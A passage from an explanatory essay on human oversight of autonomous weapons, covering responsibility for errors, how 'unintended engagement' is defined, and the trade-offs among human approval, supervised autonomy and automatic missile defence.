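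Ten officials are a small sample for a department with more than 300 AI projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding. But in February, the office that helps teach staff about them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and a monitoring requirement achieves little if a project has no one to do the monitoring.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

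If the guards injure the fishing crew, the log will record that the supervisor approved the action. How much blame she deserves depends on which condition was missing. If she had a clear picture and enough time but did not look, she bears much of the blame. If she had ten seconds and needed 25, the managers who set her caseload share the blame. Developers are responsible for leaving out a warning they knew she needed, and a commander is responsible for ordering her to follow the software.

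The US Department of Defense requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. But when many people share responsibility, each can blame someone else. The depot could reduce this risk by naming one person to ensure that each condition is met and giving that person the power to suspend the system if any is not.

How an organisation defines an error also affects what it learns. The 2012 edition of the directive defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets", as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it. The supervisor intended the guards to stop that boat, but only because she thought it was hostile. The crew of the *Vincennes* likewise intended to hit the aircraft on their screens, but they did not intend to hit an airliner.

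On a narrow reading, neither case counts as unintended, because a person chose the object that was hit. A military that used this reading would not count the mistakes that human approval is supposed to prevent. It should count any case in which the object was not what the approver believed it to be.

### Approval, supervision or neither

The first argument for having a person approve every attack is legal. Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what is happening around the target at the time, and the UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments. An approver can also notice an unexpected school bus, and relatives of the dead can ask a particular person to explain the decision. But an approver with a heavy task load may have only seconds for each case, and requiring approval can then make the process look more careful than it is. Supporters of the requirement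 therefore also have to accept a limit on the number of attacks.

Others would accept supervision within set limits. They can argue that limiting the system to a small area, a short duration and a narrow class of targets gives people more influence than a rushed approval does. The argument is convincing for a closed area and targets such as unmanned aircraft. It becomes less convincing as the area and duration grow, because the person who set the limits knows less about what the system will find. A supervisor watching several such systems may also be too busy to use her power to stop them.

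Supporters of automatic defence point out that some threats leave no time for either. The unknown aircraft at the depot takes two minutes to cover 2.4 kilometres, but a missile travelling at 800 metres a second would take three seconds. It would hit before anyone had read the alert, so requiring approval would amount to deciding not to defend the depot.

Before a missile appears, a commander can still choose when to switch on automatic mode, which speeds and directions the system should treat as a missile's, and which areas friendly aircraft must avoid. The Patriot incidents show how much depends on these choices, since automatic operation protected people from missiles but also killed three allied aircrew. The need for speed justifies automatic fire only while threats are arriving too fast for a person to decide on each shot.
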